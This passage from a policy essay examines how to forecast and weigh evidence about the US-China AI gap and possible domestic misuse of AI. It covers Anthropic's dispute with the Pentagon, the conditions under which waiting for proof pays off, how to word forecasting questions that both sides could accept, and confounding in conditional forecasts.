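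A single strong release is much weaker evidence. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported in July that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap to weeks. Within months, other analysts expected the gap to grow. Anyone who had sharply revised their estimate in July would have had to undo the revision.

### Why the evidence is poor

Much of the relevant activity is secret. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public learned of this from journalists. Even the developer may know little about how officials use its models. In the Pentagon case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government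 version of Claude after deployment. If Anthropic cannot access the deployed model, it probably cannot see what officials ask it to do.

Outsiders also learn of violations late and undercount them at first. Judge Schiltz's January count of 96 violated orders in Minnesota had grown to 210 by the end of February. In April, Lawfare released a database of about 300 immigration detention cases in which the government had violated orders, and the next day its creators realised they had missed a large number. In April 2025, the group American Oversight requested records about detention at Guantánamo Bay, and it was still waiting for some of them 19 months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Sets 9 December Deadline for Trump Admin*. The Coast Guard had spent over 14 months on five pages. If it takes that long to get records of a policy the government announced, a secret programme could run for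 years before outsiders heard of it.

Most of the available information comes from people with a stake in the dispute:

- Anthropic profits from rules against distillation, and only Anthropic holds much of the evidence for its accusations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company says it traced a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax using data about the requests and the computers that sent them.
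- The Justice Department denies widespread noncompliance with court orders, according to UNB's *DEFYING LOWER COURT RULINGS*.
- Chinese state media have an interest in making the gap look small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. On the index that Tom's Hardware used, the best Chinese model's score was 28% below the best American one's.

If a company or government would make a statement whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement should not change the estimates. Admissions that hurt the speaker are stronger evidence. Zhang had little to gain from telling his staff that ByteDance was falling behind, and a judge whom Trump appointed is less likely than a political opponent to exaggerate the administration's violations.

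The most serious harms may also become obvious only once they are hard to reverse. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. CNAS similarly argues that AGI might emerge gradually, without any event that outsiders could observe. It recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems instead of waiting for an announcement.

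### What it costs to wait for proof

Waiting for better evidence carries different risks for each danger. Many early signs of Chinese supremacy are physical, such as chip factories and large data centres. These take years to build, and an American president cannot easily hide them, so democracies usually have some time to respond. But a sudden acceleration in AI research could turn a small Chinese lead into a large one before anyone outside the laboratory understood what had happened.

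With domestic misuse, the executive controls much of the evidence. A president can weaken the inspectors, courts and press that would expose him, so proof may become harder to get as the danger grows. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which means preparing before anyone has proof that a leader wants one. But elections and courts can still reverse many early domestic abuses, whereas voters can't remove a foreign power after their country has lost a war to it or accepted its terms.

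As a rough calculation, suppose that supplying a government with models for ten years would lower the chance of authoritarian supremacy by 1 percentage point, spread evenly, so waiting a year would raise it by 0.1 points. Suppose also that if the developer supplies its models now, discovers within a year that the president is dangerous, and withdraws them, 0.5 points of misuse risk remain because agencies keep the files they have built. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, waiting is better only when the chance of discovering within the year that the president is dangerous is above 20%.

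If the coming year were decisive for the contest with China, waiting might lose 0.5 points instead of 0.1, and waiting would then never be the better choice. This is why people who expect powerful AI soon are reluctant to wait. Poor evidence also weakens the case for waiting. If a year would expose only half of the dangerous presidents, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance that the president is dangerous were above 40%. The developer might do better to decide now, with limits that it could enforce.

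### Questions that both sides could accept

"Will China dominate AI?" and "Will the president abuse AI?" are poor forecasting questions, because each side could claim to be right whatever happened. A good question specifies an event, a deadline and who decides the answer. It should also cover the obvious loopholes. For Chinese progress, it might read:

> Will a developer based in mainland China have the top-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index for at least 90 consecutive days before the end of 2028?

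The 90 days prevent one lucky release from settling the question. The question also needs a rule for what happens if Epoch stops publishing the index or changes how it works. Each side could choose a judge, those two could choose a third, and the three could pick a replacement. A country can lead on an index without having supremacy, so a second question should cover a concrete concession, such as the Philippines ending its defence agreements with the United States under Chinese pressure.

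For the domestic danger, the two sides might agree on this question:

> Before 20 January 2029, will federal officials disobey an order that the Supreme Court has upheld, and still be disobeying it 30 days after a federal judge finds in writing that they are doing so deliberately?

Requiring a finding that officials acted deliberately excludes mistakes like the one in Judge Pulliam's case. The administration's supporters might accept this requirement because an accusation would not be enough to meet it, and its critics might because a government denial would not settle the question.

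Forecasting questions about secret misuse need more careful wording. Suppose the question is whether an inspector general will report that an agency used AI to find the president's critics. If the president dismisses the inspector, there will be no report and the answer will be "no", even though the danger has probably increased. The forecasters could agree to cancel the question if the post stays empty for six months, and estimate separately how likely that is.

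Each side should also write down its likelihood ratios before the event. If both say the event would barely change their estimates, there is no point in forecasting it.

### Forecasting the effect of a contract

Conditional forecasts seem to offer a way to measure a contract's marginal effect. Forecasters estimate the chance of misuse if the company signs and the chance if it refuses, then compare the two. Once the company decides, they cancel the forecast for the option it rejected.

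The contract may not cause the difference between the forecasts, because companies are more willing to sign with governments they trust. Suppose ordinary and dangerous presidents are equally likely, and the company learns which kind it is dealing with before deciding whether to sign.

| | Ordinary president | Dangerous president |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company signs | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of misuse if it refuses | 2% | 8% |
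| Chance of misuse if it signs | 3% | 12% |

Signing raises the chance of misuse by half under either president. But most signed contracts would be with ordinary presidents and most refusals would involve dangerous ones, so accurate forecasters would put the chance of misuse at 4.8% if the company signs and 6.8% if it refuses. This makes signing appear to reduce the risk.

One remedy is to make the forecasts after the election, when the president is known, and to give the forecasters everything the company knows. Another is to randomise part of the decision. A government might let a lottery decide which offices get a new system first, though none would let one decide whether its army gets AI. Auditors could then compare how offices with and without the system searched records.

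If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case, its ruling may provide something close to a natural experiment, because the outcome would depend mainly on what a procurement law means, not on how dangerous the president is. Forecasters could estimate the chance of misuse if the court strikes down the designation and if it upholds it. The comparison would be imperfect because the Pentagon need not buy Claude even if Anthropic wins, and because a court that overrules the executive is also acting as a check on it.

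Forecasts are also too imprecise to detect effects as small as the 0.2-point changes in the earlier decision example. Questions about more common events that the contract could plausibly affect would be more useful, such as how many agencies use AI to search purchased records or how quickly the government fixes newly discovered software vulnerabilities.

### What would change their minds

Neither *2028* nor Jeffrey Ding's reply states what evidence would change its position, though both make claims that events could contradict.

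If Anthropic is right that distillation and evasion of export controls keep Chinese laboratories close, the gap should grow now that the United States has started to restrict both. In the paper's good scenario, China doesn't match major American advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If the restrictions curb both practices and Chinese laboratories are still only six months behind at the end of 2028, an important part of the argument will look wrong. But the paper doesn't say what Anthropic would recommend then. Anthropic could treat a growing gap as proof that controls work and a steady gap as proof that they need to be tighter, and then neither result would test the policy.

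Ding complains in ChinAI that the paper shows no openness to contrary evidence. He comes closer to naming evidence that would count against his own view, because his case against export controls is strongest if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power. A large military or economic effect within two or three years would therefore weaken his case, but he doesn't say that it would change his mind.

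80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China's dependence on American chips should make people reconsider the belief that the United States cannot slow down because China would catch up. It puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1. Forethought recommends that governments avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, but it doesn't say how large those risks would have to be.

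Anthropic's two prohibitions are the clearest commitments any of them has made, but they limit how the government may use Claude without specifying what evidence would lead the company to relax those limits or stop supplying the government altogether. A developer could publish such conditions before signing a contract, for example by promising to suspend service if a court finds that an agency used its models to identify the president's critics. A critic could promise to support the contract if independent auditors had full access to the agency's searches for two years and found no such use. The Pentagon could publish the reliability tests Claude would have to pass for the department to lift the designation.
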